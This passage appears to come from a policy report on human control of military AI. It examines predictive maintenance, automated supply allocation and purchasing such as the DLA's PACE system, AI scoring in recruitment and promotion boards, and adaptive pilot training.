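No single person in maintenance can do everything the agency view asks for. The mechanic needs to see which reading caused an alert and how it has changed over time, and she needs permission to inspect a part that the software classifies as healthy. The fleet's engineers need to know how many failures were missed and how many alerts were false, and they need the power to lower the alert threshold or bring back a fixed inspection. The squadron commander must be able to ground an aircraft without a penalty for missing the day's flying target. If he overrides a grounding signal, his written reason should go to someone who can fix the cause, so that he does not have to override the same signal every week.

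For flight crews, the most useful change may be clearer warnings. A count of recent chip burns that stays on the screen would have helped the Osprey's pilot more than another message to approve. A stricter rule could also remove some of the pilot's discretion, for example by requiring a landing at the nearest suitable airfield after the third chip burn. Such a rule would sometimes end flights needlessly, and it partly conflicts with the idea that human control always means leaving the decision to the person on the spot.

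Not every forecast needs this much checking. If a lorry's air conditioning fails, the driver will be uncomfortable, so nobody has to track missed failures of that kind closely. The view that human involvement should rise with possible harm works well here, provided that officials classify a program by the failures it could miss and not by the alerts it produces. Under the agency view, someone also has to look for those failures.

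Armed forces could test fairly cheaply whether human checks help. Mechanics take many gearboxes apart in workshops, so their true condition is known. Researchers could give experienced maintainers old recordings from these gearboxes, including some that were failing although the model had classed them as healthy. One group would see the recordings with the model's prediction, another would see them without it, and a third would record its own judgement before seeing the prediction. If the second and third groups found failures that the first missed, there would be a strong case for independent checks before release. If no group found the failures that the model had missed, asking people to look harder would be pointless, and the money should go to better sensors and more frequent inspections.

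## Logistics: who sets priorities when software allocates supplies

When supplies are short, allocation decisions are harder to check than a prediction about a gearbox, which a workshop can test by taking the gearbox apart. Software may send fuel to one unit and leave another short without making any arithmetic error, and whether that was right depends on which unit's need mattered more. People therefore have to set the software's priorities as well as catch its errors.

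### From a forecast to a delivery

Supply planning usually starts with a forecast of demand. Suppose a depot issues 20 helicopter pumps a week and a new batch takes six weeks to arrive. The depot needs 120 pumps to cover the wait, plus a reserve for weeks of high demand. With a reserve of 40, a simple program would reorder whenever the stock fell to 160. Machine learning can improve on the estimate of 20 a week, but someone still has to choose the reserve. A larger reserve costs more but leaves fewer helicopters waiting for a pump.

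Forecasts based on past orders are least reliable when a war changes what units use. The Defense Logistics Agency has acknowledged that its planning models were limited by relying solely on past demand. It set a target of 85 percent for "planned support accuracy" by September 2026, according to DVIDS's *DLA Troop Support begins journey to predictive data with AI integration* (2026). An overall figure like this could be high even if the forecasts for a few vital items were poor.

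Planners also decide where to keep stock and how to move it. Pumps stored near the front arrive sooner but are easier for an enemy to destroy, and the quickest road may be the most dangerous. Allocation means deciding who gets how much, which becomes difficult only when total requests exceed the depot's stock.

### A hundred tonnes and three requests

A depot has 100 tonnes of supplies for the next convoy. One combat unit asks for 60 tonnes, another for 50 and a field hospital for 40. The staff has set the software to value each tonne at 3 points for the first unit, 2 for the second and 1 for the hospital. The software maximizes the total points without exceeding 100 tonnes or giving anyone more than they asked for. It fills the request worth the most points per tonne first, so it sends 60 tonnes to the first unit, 40 to the second and none to the hospital, for 260 points.

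If the staff requires at least 20 tonnes for the hospital, the software sends 60, 20 and 20 tonnes, for a total of 240 points. The table shows the effects of other small changes.

| Setting | First unit | Second unit | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of 3, 2 and 1 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Same values, 20-tonne minimum for the hospital | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Hospital's value raised to 1.9 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
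| Hospital's value raised to 2.1 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Original values, but the first unit asks for 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Raising the hospital's value from 1 to 1.9 does not change the allocation, but at 2.1 the hospital gets everything it asked for and the second unit gets nothing. With fixed values per tonne, the software splits supplies between them only if their values are exactly equal. A staff that wants both to receive something must set a minimum for each, or use values that fall as each recipient's stocks fill up.

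An officer who approves individual deliveries would see one order for 60 tonnes and another for 40. Both match genuine requests, so she has no reason to refuse either. The hospital gets nothing, so she has no hospital order to question. The important decision was made earlier by whoever chose the values and left out a minimum, possibly a contractor setting up the program for a different operation.

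### Software that places the orders

Grand-Clément expects AI to be able to recommend purchases, among other logistics tasks, by about 2035. The US military has let simpler software make purchases itself for two decades. In May 2004 the Defense Logistics Agency introduced the Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation system (PACE), which followed fixed rules and was not AI. PACE requested quotes online, compared them, chose a supplier and put a contracting officer's electronic signature on the contract. In the fiscal years 2008 to 2010, it awarded 333,304 contracts without any human step, worth over $1.5 billion in total and about $4,500 each on average, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Controls Governing the Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation System Need Improvement* (2012).

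The officers received no notice before or after PACE used their signatures. The inspector general held that this broke the law on electronic signatures, because officers cannot approve contracts they have never seen. The agency replied that the officers had authorised the software to act for them and needed to know only the rules it followed.

The dispute over contract law was also about whether people should control each order or the rules behind all of them. The inspector general seems right that a signature should mean somebody has read the document. The agency had a point about control, since someone who can change the rules has more influence over 100,000 orders than someone who signs each one. But lending her signature gives an officer no say in the rules. If she then has to answer for a bad order, she becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system she had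 little control over.

For fully automated purchases above $3,000, PACE checked whether a price was reasonable using the same percentage, whatever the size of the order. A tolerance of 10 percent, for example, would allow an extra $300 on a $3,000 order but $9,000 on a $90,000 one. The rule applied to 91,413 purchases worth $1.3 billion, and the inspector general called the actual percentage generally excessive. The agency later changed PACE to let each of its supply chains adjust the percentage.

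Another rule resembles the choice between the combat units and the hospital. Emergency buyers handled all top-priority requests for items not in stock. At the next priority level, they handled aviation requests, while requests for medical items went through PACE. Officials had feared there were too few buyers to handle every urgent request. One unit requested 360 elastic bandages at the second level and waited 88 days for them. A buyer might not have been quicker, but the rule had put aviation parts ahead of bandages, and nobody reviewing an order for bandages would have seen that it did.

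Automation has grown since then. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Doing Business With DLA* (2016) reported that software evaluated and awarded 85 percent of the agency's solicitations. By June 2025 the agency had fully automated over 90 percent of its contract actions, typically completing them within seconds, according to Pray's *DLA transforms technical data management for enhanced efficiency* (2025). PACE was limited to $100,000 per purchase, whereas the agency's *Master Solicitation for Simplified Acquisition* (2026) covers automated purchases up to a legal threshold that a rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised from $250,000 to $350,000.

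The Defense Logistics Agency is also adopting AI agents, though it is hard to tell how many. Konkel (2026), in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*, reported that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously. The agency has separately described nearly 200 "robotic process automations", a term for scripts that repeat fixed steps. Since the numbers match, some of the agents may be older scripts under a new name. The difference matters for control because a faulty script tends to repeat the same error, while an agent that chooses its own steps could place an order that nobody thought to forbid.

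Agents are also moving closer to the troops. In 2017, the US Army was already planning to extend AI from its Stryker armoured vehicles to other logistics (Stone, 2017, *Army logistics integrating new AI, cloud capabilities*). It is now developing CheckMate, an app meant to let soldiers diagnose a vehicle's fault with AI and order the part from the same device (Grant, 2026, *Army previews apps that put supply chain power into Soldier's hands*).

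### Approving each order or setting the limits

In the video *The Human-AI Advantage* (Chada, 2026), the Defense Logistics Agency promotes AI as a way to automate "millions of acquisition actions" while people provide the judgement. Both are possible only if people exercise most of that judgement through the rules the software follows. They can do this in several ways, each with weaknesses.

| Form of control | What people decide | When it fails |
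|---|---|---|
| Approval of each order | Whether this order goes ahead | There are thousands of orders, or the harm comes from an order nobody placed |
| Aims and minimums | Who comes first, and what nobody may go without | Requests are false or missing, or the situation changes and the settings do not |
| Spending caps | How much an order may cost | Many small orders add up, or a cheap item is vital |
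| Exception alerts | Which orders a person must see | Alerts pile up, or the software is not looking for the problem |
| Audits | Which past orders to examine, and what to change | The harm comes first, or the sample misses automated orders |

The Defense Logistics Agency handles about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, according to Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025). Checking each order for one minute would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working full time. The agency spends billions and could afford that, but a reviewer who has time only to read the item, quantity and price could not find out whether one unit needs the goods more than another.

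**Spending caps** limit the loss from one bad order but do little against a supplier who keeps every order small. According to Federal News Network's *Man convicted of selling defective parts to Defense Logistics Agency* (2011), a man and his partners used 18 front companies to win 1,000 contracts. They charged $4.4 million for parts that had cost $200,000, an average of $4,400 a contract. It is unclear whether software awarded any of the contracts, and human buyers can be deceived in the same way. Capping the total paid to linked companies would help more than lowering the cap on each order, if the software can identify the links.

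**Exception alerts** refer a case to a person when it fails the software's checks. In 2008–10, PACE referred 38 percent of its awards, usually because of the price. Adarryl Roberts, the Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer, now wants to keep more orders automated without having to "kick out for a human to go and fix it", Nextgov reported. That would be an improvement if the orders had fewer faults, but not if the agency just loosened the checks. Staff can also receive more alerts than they can review. One agency official said of reviewing faulty finance transactions, "It's too much for us to keep up with." Overloaded staff may start waving alerts through, as F-35 squadrons did with faulty parts records.

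Audits can find a bad rule that no single order reveals, but the inspector general found that PACE's auditors mostly reviewed other purchases. One supply centre picked its most expensive small purchases for review. Its sample for September 2010 ranged from $83,828 to $99,999 and contained no PACE awards. At another centre, only 27 of the 671 awards that reviewers examined came from PACE. A third centre reviewed PACE every month, but it compared unit prices without allowing for quantity and could not show that it had corrected anything. The agency then began including representative samples of PACE awards, which any armed force could do at little cost.

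Haste weakens several of these controls at once. Staff have less time to read alerts, and caps may rise when checking is hardest. Under the Federal Register rule, the US limit for the smallest class of purchase is $15,000, but it rises to $25,000 or $40,000 for purchases that support contingency operations or defence against certain attacks. Higher limits may be right in an emergency, when waiting for paperwork could lead to deaths, but they should probably expire when the emergency ends.

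Software may also treat a lost connection as a lack of need. If the field hospital is cut off, its request for 40 tonnes never arrives and the depot's program divides everything between the combat units. US Army officials expect "low bandwidth or denied environments" in a large war, according to Federal News Network's *Army’s Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026). A safer program would treat a disconnected hospital's use as unchanged from last week. The local commander would also need authority to release supplies when she cannot reach headquarters.

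Links between programs can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose CheckMate misdiagnoses a loose cable as a dead alternator on 500 lorries. The soldiers order 500 alternators, each cheap enough to fall below any spending cap. Forecasting software then registers a jump in demand, and buying software orders more. The error could also make those lorries look unfit in Weapon System 360, which DVIDS's *How Army Sustainment is shaping the future battlefield* (2026) says has become the Army's authoritative system for readiness. A commander might then drop them from a plan. An alert on the total number of alternators ordered would catch the problem much sooner than a check on any one order.

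### The wounded, prisoners and civilians

International humanitarian law governs some supply decisions even when no attack is involved. Under the First Geneva Convention, armed forces must care for the wounded and sick soldiers in their power, including the enemy's, and only urgent medical reasons justify treating one before another. The Third Convention requires rations that keep prisoners of war in good health and prevent weight loss. The Fourth Convention requires an occupying power to ensure food and medical supplies for the population "to the fullest extent of the means available to it".

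A points system is a poor way to represent duties to prisoners and occupied populations, because a large enough military need can override them. Prisoners' rations should be a minimum that the software cannot cut in favor of ammunition. The duty to an occupied population depends on what the occupier can manage, so it cannot be set as a fixed number. Somebody has to judge what is possible and record the reasons.

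Sending the hospital nothing can be lawful, since it may already have three weeks of supplies. It would therefore make more sense to set the minimum in days of stock than in tonnes, because twenty tonnes might be generous on a quiet day but far too little after a battle.

A staff can also break the law unintentionally through the values it gives the software. If the staff values medicine by how many soldiers it returns to duty, the software will favour the army's own lightly wounded over badly wounded prisoners. Prisoners and civilians also rarely file supply requests, so the program allocates them nothing unless an officer has the job of entering their needs.

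People who want human control only over the use of force can fairly point out that the conventions require prisoners to be fed but do not require a human to decide on every meal. Software that reliably delivered the rations would satisfy the law. But a commander remains responsible for the result, and she can hardly ensure that prisoners are fed if she does not know what minimum the program applies. A legal adviser will protect prisoners better by reviewing the program's values and minimums before an operation than by looking at delivery orders.

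### The case for leaving routine orders to software

Most orders are routine. When a depot runs low on oil filters and three suppliers offer the same filter, a person who studies the quotes will nearly always make the same choice as the software, but take longer. The Defense Logistics Agency estimates that its automations save 300,000 working hours a year, and PACE was created partly to free a small staff for complicated contracts.

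Human review can also weaken a force, for example when lorries stand idle because a filter is waiting for a signature. Even the delayed bandages offer some support for automation, because urgent requests stayed in PACE due to a shortage of emergency buyers. The inspector general suggested either taking all such requests out of PACE or making it process them faster. The second remedy would have required better software but no additional approvals. The same audit found that the agency had generally applied its controls and rules for PACE uniformly, whereas hundreds of tired buyers might apply rules less consistently.

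This is a strong case, and a rule requiring a person to approve every oil filter would be hard to defend. The difficulty is deciding what counts as routine. Price is a poor guide, since the bandages cost only $1,894 in total. In another case, a contractor illegally obtained cheap parts such as bolts and washers abroad and sold them to the US military. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office (2024), the agency told the court that nonconforming parts might get into weapon systems before it could identify them. An order is routine if a mistake in it would do little harm and somebody would notice in time to correct it. By that test, software could on its own buy most of an army's stationery and filters, but blood plasma and ejection-seat parts would need closer attention whatever their price.

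### Who needs the power to change an allocation

On the agency view, the commander needs to see the whole allocation, including who receives nothing, and what others would lose if she changed it. She doesn't need to see every delivery. In the example, the screen could show that each extra tonne for the hospital takes one from the second unit. She can then choose the values and minimums herself and adjust them as the battle changes. If a contractor or a distant headquarters has fixed them, she has little control over her supplies, however many orders she approves.

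Planners need the power to take a single item out of the automated process. The Defense Logistics Agency's *13.003 Policy* allows this but makes automation the default for most items. Each exclusion needs a recorded reason and approval from the head of the contracting activity, and must be listed in a monthly report. Those records could show where the software performs badly. But leaving an item in the system requires no such approval, so a busy planner may let a doubtful order through. Beck, Eckman and colleagues found a similar effect when rejecting an AI's suggestion took extra work. Planners should be able to hold an order immediately and give their reasons later.

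The units that depend on the supplies also need some power over how they are allocated. The hospital's staff will notice a shortage before anyone at the depot does, but they can't object to an allocation unless they see it. Before the convoy leaves, they should receive the reason for a cut and the name of someone who can reverse it.

An armed force could compare these arrangements by replaying the supply requests from an old exercise and adding an inflated request, a hospital that has lost its connection and a prisoner camp that nobody has entered in the system. Some staffs would approve deliveries one at a time. Others would set the values and minimums and see the full allocation. In a third version, the software would run alone on settings from the original exercise. The organisers would record who ran short and how soon anyone noticed. If the staffs approving single deliveries found the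 missing hospital as often as those who saw the full allocation, there would be less reason to prefer control through limits. If the software alone did as well as either group, that would be good evidence for trusting ordinary management, at least for supplies that the exercise covered.

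## Recruitment and promotion: what is owed to the people being scored

People whom software scores for military recruitment or promotion may not know that the scores exist, whereas staff at a field hospital that gets too little from a convoy at least know that they are short of supplies. The people being scored belong to the force or want to join it, and the scores are about them, so their own agency matters as well as that of the officials who use the software.

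The AutoPractices Project wrote its definition of human agency mainly for people who build, buy and use military AI. For the person being scored, agency would mean being able to find out that software has assessed her, understand which information affected her score, correct any errors in it, and appeal to someone who can change the result.

### Finding, placing and keeping people

Personnel software that doesn't score people could still keep someone out of a military career. US Army recruiters have a chatbot, SSG Star, that answers questions about regulations and waivers. It had about 12,000 authorised users in 2026, according to DVIDS's *SSG Star Delivers AI Recruiting Power to Accessions Information Environment*, and its developers want it to fill in forms as well. If the chatbot's answer wrongly rules out an applicant because of an old knee injury, the recruiter may send her home, and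 neither of them will know that software made the mistake.

Models can also influence whom recruiters look for. *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management* (Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that finds people who resemble those who have completed the long training for Special Forces. Such a model could spare many people a course they would fail. But someone it overlooks never hears from a recruiter and has no decision to appeal.

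Once people have joined, software can suggest where they should go next. In April 2026 the US Navy announced it was expanding a pilot program that recommends jobs for sailors based on their skills and experience (Military Times, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Recommendations for the Air Force Officer Assignment System* (Calkins, Graham and colleagues, 2024) suggests trying an algorithm that combines officers' preferences with those of the offices that need them. This would give officers some say before anyone decides, which may matter more to them than an appeal afterwards.

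A proposal in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would go further by authorising a pilot program ranging from data-driven recruiting to predicting which service members may leave. A commander who sees such a prediction about a sergeant might offer her a better post. But he might also stop sending her on courses because he expects her to leave, and she would find it hard to disprove a forecast of her own behaviour.

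### Models that learn from past boards

A US promotion board is a panel of senior personnel that reads candidates' records and decides whom to recommend. Much of each record consists of supervisors' written reports. RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the US armed forces, has been testing since at least 2021 whether models can read these reports. Schulker, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, describe a fairly simple method:

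1. Analysts break the text of officers' reports into individual terms.
2. They record which terms appear in each officer's reports.
3. They fit a model to the decisions of past boards, which gives each term a weight.
4. The model uses those weights to predict what a board would decide about a new candidate.
5. The program can then list the statements that helped or hurt the candidate most.

The researchers used this to predict promotions to lieutenant colonel and colonel, and the scores another kind of board gave officers competing for further education. Simple models predicted about as well as deep learning, a more complex method whose results are much harder to explain. This matters to the person scored, because an army that can get nearly the same accuracy from a model that shows which phrases counted has little excuse for using one that doesn't.

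RAND has since extended the system to senior enlisted personnel. *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System for Air Force Active-Duty Officers* (Hyde, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy, with the best results coming from combining the text with administrative data. It recommends that the Air Force put the system into operation and explore using it to give personnel automated feedback.

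For a program that predicts promotions, accuracy mostly means agreement with past boards. If boards promote 80 of every 100 candidates, a program that predicts promotion for everybody is right 80 percent of the time without using any information about them. Even a model that matched every past decision would not show that the boards had chosen the best officers, and it would repeat any prejudice they had. Breaking Defense gave the example of an experimental Amazon hiring program that was trained on a mostly male workforce and learned to exclude women.

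The reports may also be a poor guide to performance. GAO interviewed 19 board members and 31 officers about them. The board members thought the reports gave them enough information, but some officers said misused or overused narrative could hide where someone needed to improve. If those officers are right, a model may partly score how well a candidate's supervisor writes.

These are reasons for caution, but human boards have prejudices too. Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense*, accept that machine learning can introduce bias but do not think decisions by people alone are preferable, because officials can audit and constrain an algorithm. An auditor can change one phrase in a file, run the model again and see whether the score changes, which is impossible with a board that has already read the file. This is a good argument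 for using models, provided that someone does the audits.

### The files that nobody reads

The US Army has gone furthest in using such software. For battalion commands in fiscal 2025, a machine-learning algorithm reviewed the files of every active-duty officer who chose to compete and listed those to invite for assessment. It finished in under 18 hours, while people usually take up to eight weeks, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Federal News Network had earlier described the Army's plan to replace about three weeks of file review by generals with about three days of quality control.

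In October 2025 the Army announced that it was bringing AI into promotion boards for noncommissioned officers. Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process* reported that the software scores evaluation reports and screens out soldiers who are not competitive, so board members can spend their time on the rest. Colonel Tom Malejko of Army Human Resources Command said that people could override the computer at each step. The Army keeps the software from using the ethnic associations of a soldier's name, or the soldier's branch or rank.

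The command's experience with officers suggests that this may not be enough. One year the algorithm left military intelligence officers off the invitation list because reports in certain branches used different wording, and people had to add more than 30 officers it had missed. Hiding a soldier's branch would not have fixed this, because the wording itself revealed the branch. Major General Hope Rampy, who leads the command, said the algorithm had improved and that people had to add only a handful of officers the year before she spoke. That is encouraging, although the number of officers added also depends on how carefully people checked for omissions.

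The promise that people can override the software also conflicts with the reason for using it. The Army saves time because board members do not read the files that the software screens out. As with gearboxes that trigger no alert, they cannot correct a mistake in a file they never open. The soldier whose file it is would be most likely to notice the mistake, but the officials quoted in Task & Purpose did not say whether the soldier would learn that software had screened the file out.

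The US Air Force is more cautious, at least in its public statements. David Wolfe, its most senior enlisted airman, said in May 2026 that the service was "not letting AI pick" people for promotion but was automating work in the background, Military Times reported. The experiments draw on how boards chose people in the past, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Background work can still influence a decision, for example by highlighting one award but not another.

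In MyBaseGuide's *The Air Force is Testing AI for Promotion Boards*, Mickey Addison, a retired Air Force colonel, already advises airmen to check that every award is on file and to use standard terms that software can easily parse. Checking the file improves the data, but using standard terms might just teach supervisors to write for the software.

Military Times' *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026) reports that colonels and Navy captains will take a new test of planning and decision-making before boards consider them for promotion to one-star general or admiral. In some versions, an AI-powered adversary responds to the officer's moves. The Marine Corps plans to assess up to 175 colonels for eight hours on an AI-enabled platform. These details come from internal plans that Fox News obtained and the Pentagon had not confirmed.

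The first tests should take place from February to June 2027, and the Pentagon has not decided how much they will count. An adversary that reacts to each player creates an unusual fairness problem, because no two officers face quite the same test. A captain who loses can reasonably ask whether her opponent was harder than her rival's. Evaluators could answer only if they had records of both games and a way to compare their difficulty.

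### A pattern that single files don't show

Suppose software scores 300 applicants for a technical branch, and everyone above a cut-off passes.

| Group | Applicants | Pass | Fail | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Second | 100 | 35 | 65 | 35% |

The second group's pass rate is 0.7 times the first group's (35 ÷ 50). Under a rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning that a selection method may be unfair to a group. The second group would need five more passes, 40 in total, to reach 0.8.

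An official could conscientiously review the files of all 165 failed applicants, one at a time, and never learn that one group fails far more often than the other. Each file contains a score below the cut-off and a plausible reason for it, such as little experience with electronics. She might find a wrong date or a missing certificate, but no file contains the pass rates. Somebody has to count the results by group, which means keeping a record of each applicant's group even if the model is not allowed to use it.

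This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If both groups had the same probability of passing, a difference this large would arise only about 1.4 percent of the time. With a fifth as many applicants (20 of 40 and 7 of 20 passing), the ratio would still be 0.7, but chance would produce such a gap more than a quarter of the time. Small branches may therefore have to combine several years of results.

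The ratio also can't show whether the test is wrong, because it depends on how many people pass, not on how many could do the job. Suppose only 35 people in the second group could do the job and the test passed exactly those 35. Then it rejected nobody in the group who was qualified, and raising the group's pass rate to 50 percent would admit 15 people who weren't. But if 50 people in the group were qualified, the same results would mean that the test wrongly rejected at least 15.

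Gelder and colleagues make the general point that no correction can close every kind of gap between groups at once, so officials have to choose which gap matters most. Some corrections may be lawful only in limited circumstances. A better first step is to ask whether the job needs what the test measures. If the branch teaches electronics from the beginning, it could stop scoring applicants on their experience with electronics and see whether the gap shrinks.

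### Which laws protect a soldier

Civilian law has many rules on automated decisions about jobs. Most cover soldiers only in part, and some are weaker than they were in 2024.

| Rule | What it offers the person scored | Does it cover armed forces? | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, employment systems | Notice, human oversight and, for some decisions, an explanation | Not systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes | In force, but these duties start in December 2027 |
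| EU data-protection law | Limits on fully automated decisions; a right to contest them | Partly; it varies by country | In force |
| UK data-protection law | Similar rights | Yes, except where defence requires an exemption | In force; Parliament loosened the rules on automated decisions in 2025 |
| US Framework of 2024 | Notice of adverse decisions; human reconsideration where practicable | Yes | Almost certainly rescinded in June 2026 |
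| US law on job discrimination | A way to challenge selection methods that disadvantage a group | Civilian staff, generally not uniformed members | In force, with less federal enforcement since 2025 |

The EU AI Act classes software that screens applicants or informs promotions as high-risk. Its military exclusion is broad, but it covers only systems used "exclusively" for military purposes, and it is debatable whether choosing a payroll clerk is a military purpose. A company that sells the same hiring program to banks and to an army has to comply for its civilian customers, so the army may get a better product without being bound by the act. The EU's lawmakers justified the exclusion partly by arguing that public international law is a more suitable framework for lethal force and other military activities, but that law contains little about promotion boards.

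EU data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. An employer might try to avoid this by having a person sign each rejection. In a 2023 case about credit ratings, the EU's Court of Justice made that harder by ruling that producing a score can itself count as the decision if its recipient relies heavily on it. A recruiting office that nearly always follows the software's cut-off would resemble that case. But the law does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, and governments may restrict people's rights under it for defence reasons.

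In the United States, the 2024 Framework came closest to giving scored soldiers what they need. Its rules for AI that affects federal personnel required agencies to tell people when AI had informed an adverse decision about them. The Framework is almost certainly no longer in force, so soldiers have to rely mainly on older procedures.

The 0.8 rule offers them limited help. It comes from guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 and was never a precise legal limit. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination of this kind, but his order could not change the statute that lets people sue. Courts have generally held that the statute does not protect uniformed personnel. An army can still use the ratio as a warning sign, and needs only a spreadsheet to calculate it.

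Promotion law may offer officers more protection. Congress regulates officer boards in detail, and Malejko said the Army needed further authority from Congress before it could use AI to help select officers. Gelder and colleagues note that Pentagon policy has let officer boards consider "automated computer summaries" of a candidate's record since 2013. A board that reads a summary still considers the candidate, but AI screening may exclude her before the board sees her file. Addison thinks a candidate whom a board passes over after undisclosed AI sorting would have grounds for a complaint or a petition to correct her records. This is a commentator's opinion, not a court's, but it is plausible if the board never considered her file.

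### The argument against military exceptions

Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, criticise the official sessions of the UN's June 2026 meeting in Geneva for treating military AI as entirely separate from civilian AI. Joris works for ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, and the other two work for Privacy International. They argue that companies build military and civilian AI with the same technology, that states have already accepted principles of transparency and accountability for AI in general, and that human rights law continues to apply in war. They add that this law ordinarily covers research, procurement and everyday use, and that collecting data about people requires a legal basis. They would accept special rules where the military really needs them.

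At the same meeting, Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military domain* was stricter. It argued that states should not use "defence" as a blanket reason to avoid regulation and should demonstrate legality, necessity, proportionality and independent oversight for every military AI system.

Neither text is about personnel. Joris and colleagues mainly discuss surveillance data, target lists and the companies that supply armies. But their argument is stronger for recruitment than for most of their own examples, because a peacetime army sorting job applications does almost exactly what a large civilian employer does.

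There is still a reasonable case for exceptions. If an army explained to every rejected candidate for an intelligence unit why she failed, a hostile service could send applicants to collect the explanations and use them to coach later ones. A country that has to mobilise 100,000 people in a month can't give each of them a hearing about where they serve. Soldiers also accept orders that no civilian employer could give, and a commander may need to fill a dangerous post with somebody who would rather not go.

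Courts have dealt with similar claims by looking at particular jobs. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice let Britain keep women out of the Royal Marines, where even a cook had to be ready to fight, but a few months later it ruled that Germany could not bar women from nearly all armed posts. The European Court of Human Rights also ruled in 1999 that Britain had violated the right to private life by discharging gay service members. It found too little evidence for the British government's argument that their presence would harm morale and fighting power. None of these cases involved software, but they suggest that an army should have to justify an exception for each use, which is easier for an intelligence unit than for a pay office.

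### Civilian rules for a military employer

Civilian employment principles fit recruitment and promotion better than weapons principles do. The weapons principles are useful for naming who is responsible, training users and limiting a test to the jobs it has been checked for. But they leave out the role of justifying decisions, which is central here because an applicant needs reasons before she can contest a score. They also have no equivalent of "contestability", a timely way to challenge a system that significantly affects someone, which Devitt and Copeland report is among Australia's voluntary principles for civilian AI.

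People who want human control only for the use of force could agree with all of this and still fairly argue that fair hiring is a matter for employment law and needs no doctrine borrowed from weapons. But soldiers often lack the protection of that law. DiNapoli compares a military personnel office with the Treasury, but a Treasury clerk can usually bring a discrimination claim that a sergeant can't, and she can resign if she loses, while the sergeant may have years left to serve. If armed forces want to rely on ordinary management here, they first have to give soldiers the employment rights that normally come with it.

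If human involvement should rise with possible harm, a chatbot could have lighter rules than a promotion screen. When software affects a career, the person scored should be told that it assessed her and the main reasons for a low score. She should also have a chance to correct her record before the board meets and to appeal to someone who did not rely on the same score. For secret posts, an army could delay or shorten the explanation and still have an independent official check the file. Somebody also has to monitor pass rates by group, because only people who suspect that something is wrong will appeal.

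Armed forces could test some of the facts still in dispute. The Army could return a random sample of screened-out files to the promotion board without identifying them. If the board ranked hardly any of them high enough for promotion, the screen would be working as intended. To test whether explaining scores leads people to tailor their writing to the algorithm, the Air Force could give half its officers the feedback that Hyde and colleagues propose. It could then compare how well the scores in each half predict later performance, as judged by people who have not seen the scores.

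Recruitment scores are harder to test, because the army would have to admit some applicants who scored just below the cut-off and follow them through training. If nearly all of them failed, appeals would rarely change a result, and the case for allowing appeals would depend mostly on respect for the applicant. Many civilian employers have to give reasons and hear complaints even when their original decision was right.

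## Training: whether reliance on AI weakens the skills that control needs

Training software helps people develop the skills that every check described so far depends on. A planner has to recognise an odd forecast, for example, and a mechanic has to recognise a worn gear. People who lose these skills, or never acquire them because software did the work, may still have the power to refuse a recommendation but not know when to use it.

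"AI training" can mean three things in an armed force. Software can teach, by choosing lessons, playing an opponent or grading an exercise. It can help decide who is qualified. Instructors can also train people to use AI in their jobs. Good results with one are little evidence of good results with the others. For example, a pilot who learned quickly from an automated tutor may still come to depend on a planning assistant.

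### How an adaptive trainer chooses the next exercise

Many adaptive training programs continually update an estimate of the probability that a trainee has mastered a skill. Suppose a flight training program starts with a 50 percent estimate that a trainee can handle an engine failure. Its designers assume that a trainee with the skill will pass the exercise 90 percent of the time, and that one without it will pass 20 percent of the time by luck. After one pass, the estimate rises to 82 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.55). After one failure, it falls to 11 percent. The program then picks an exercise that the trainee will probably but not certainly pass, or moves on once the estimate exceeds a threshold such as 95 percent.

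Three passes in a row raise the estimate to 99 percent, but that figure depends on the assumption about how often an unskilled trainee passes by luck. If the simulated engine always fails at the same altitude and for the same reason, a trainee can memorise which switches to press without learning to diagnose the fault. Suppose memorising lets an unskilled trainee pass 80 percent of the time. The correct estimate after three passes is then only 59 percent, but the program still shows 99. Simulated opponents have the same weakness if a trainee can learn their habits. Varying the exercise helps, but only a test outside the simulator can show whether the skill carries over.

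### What the flying programs measured

The US Air Force started Pilot Training Next in 2018 to try out virtual reality and AI. *Pilot Training Next* (Lewis and Livingston, 2018) says the programme aimed to cut basic pilot training from 12 months to six. Thirteen of the 15 officers in the first class passed, according to AVweb's *Air Force Tries VR Training*. *The Air Force's Virtual Reality Fighter Training Is Working Best* (2021) reported that three classes had produced 41 graduates by March 2021, and that the service was still trying to get "hardcore data" on students' progress. Without a comparable group on the ordinary course, these figures can't show whether the new methods taught flying better.

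The Air Force later kept 220 of the virtual-reality trainers for its regular courses but removed them from students' homes, according to AviationPros' *The Air Force Is Producing New Pilots Much Faster*. It also ran a more careful comparison, described in *Pilot Training Transformation* (Emerson, Halverson and colleagues, 2022), in which instructors graded 150 students from the old and revised courses on a demanding simulated flight. Using a simulator meant that every student could face the same emergencies, which would have been impossible in the air, but it may also have favoured students who had trained more in simulators. At the base that taught both courses, students on the revised course who had finished the first flying stage reported an average of about 200 hours' flight experience, compared with 146 for those on the old course, so flight experience could also explain a difference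 in grades.

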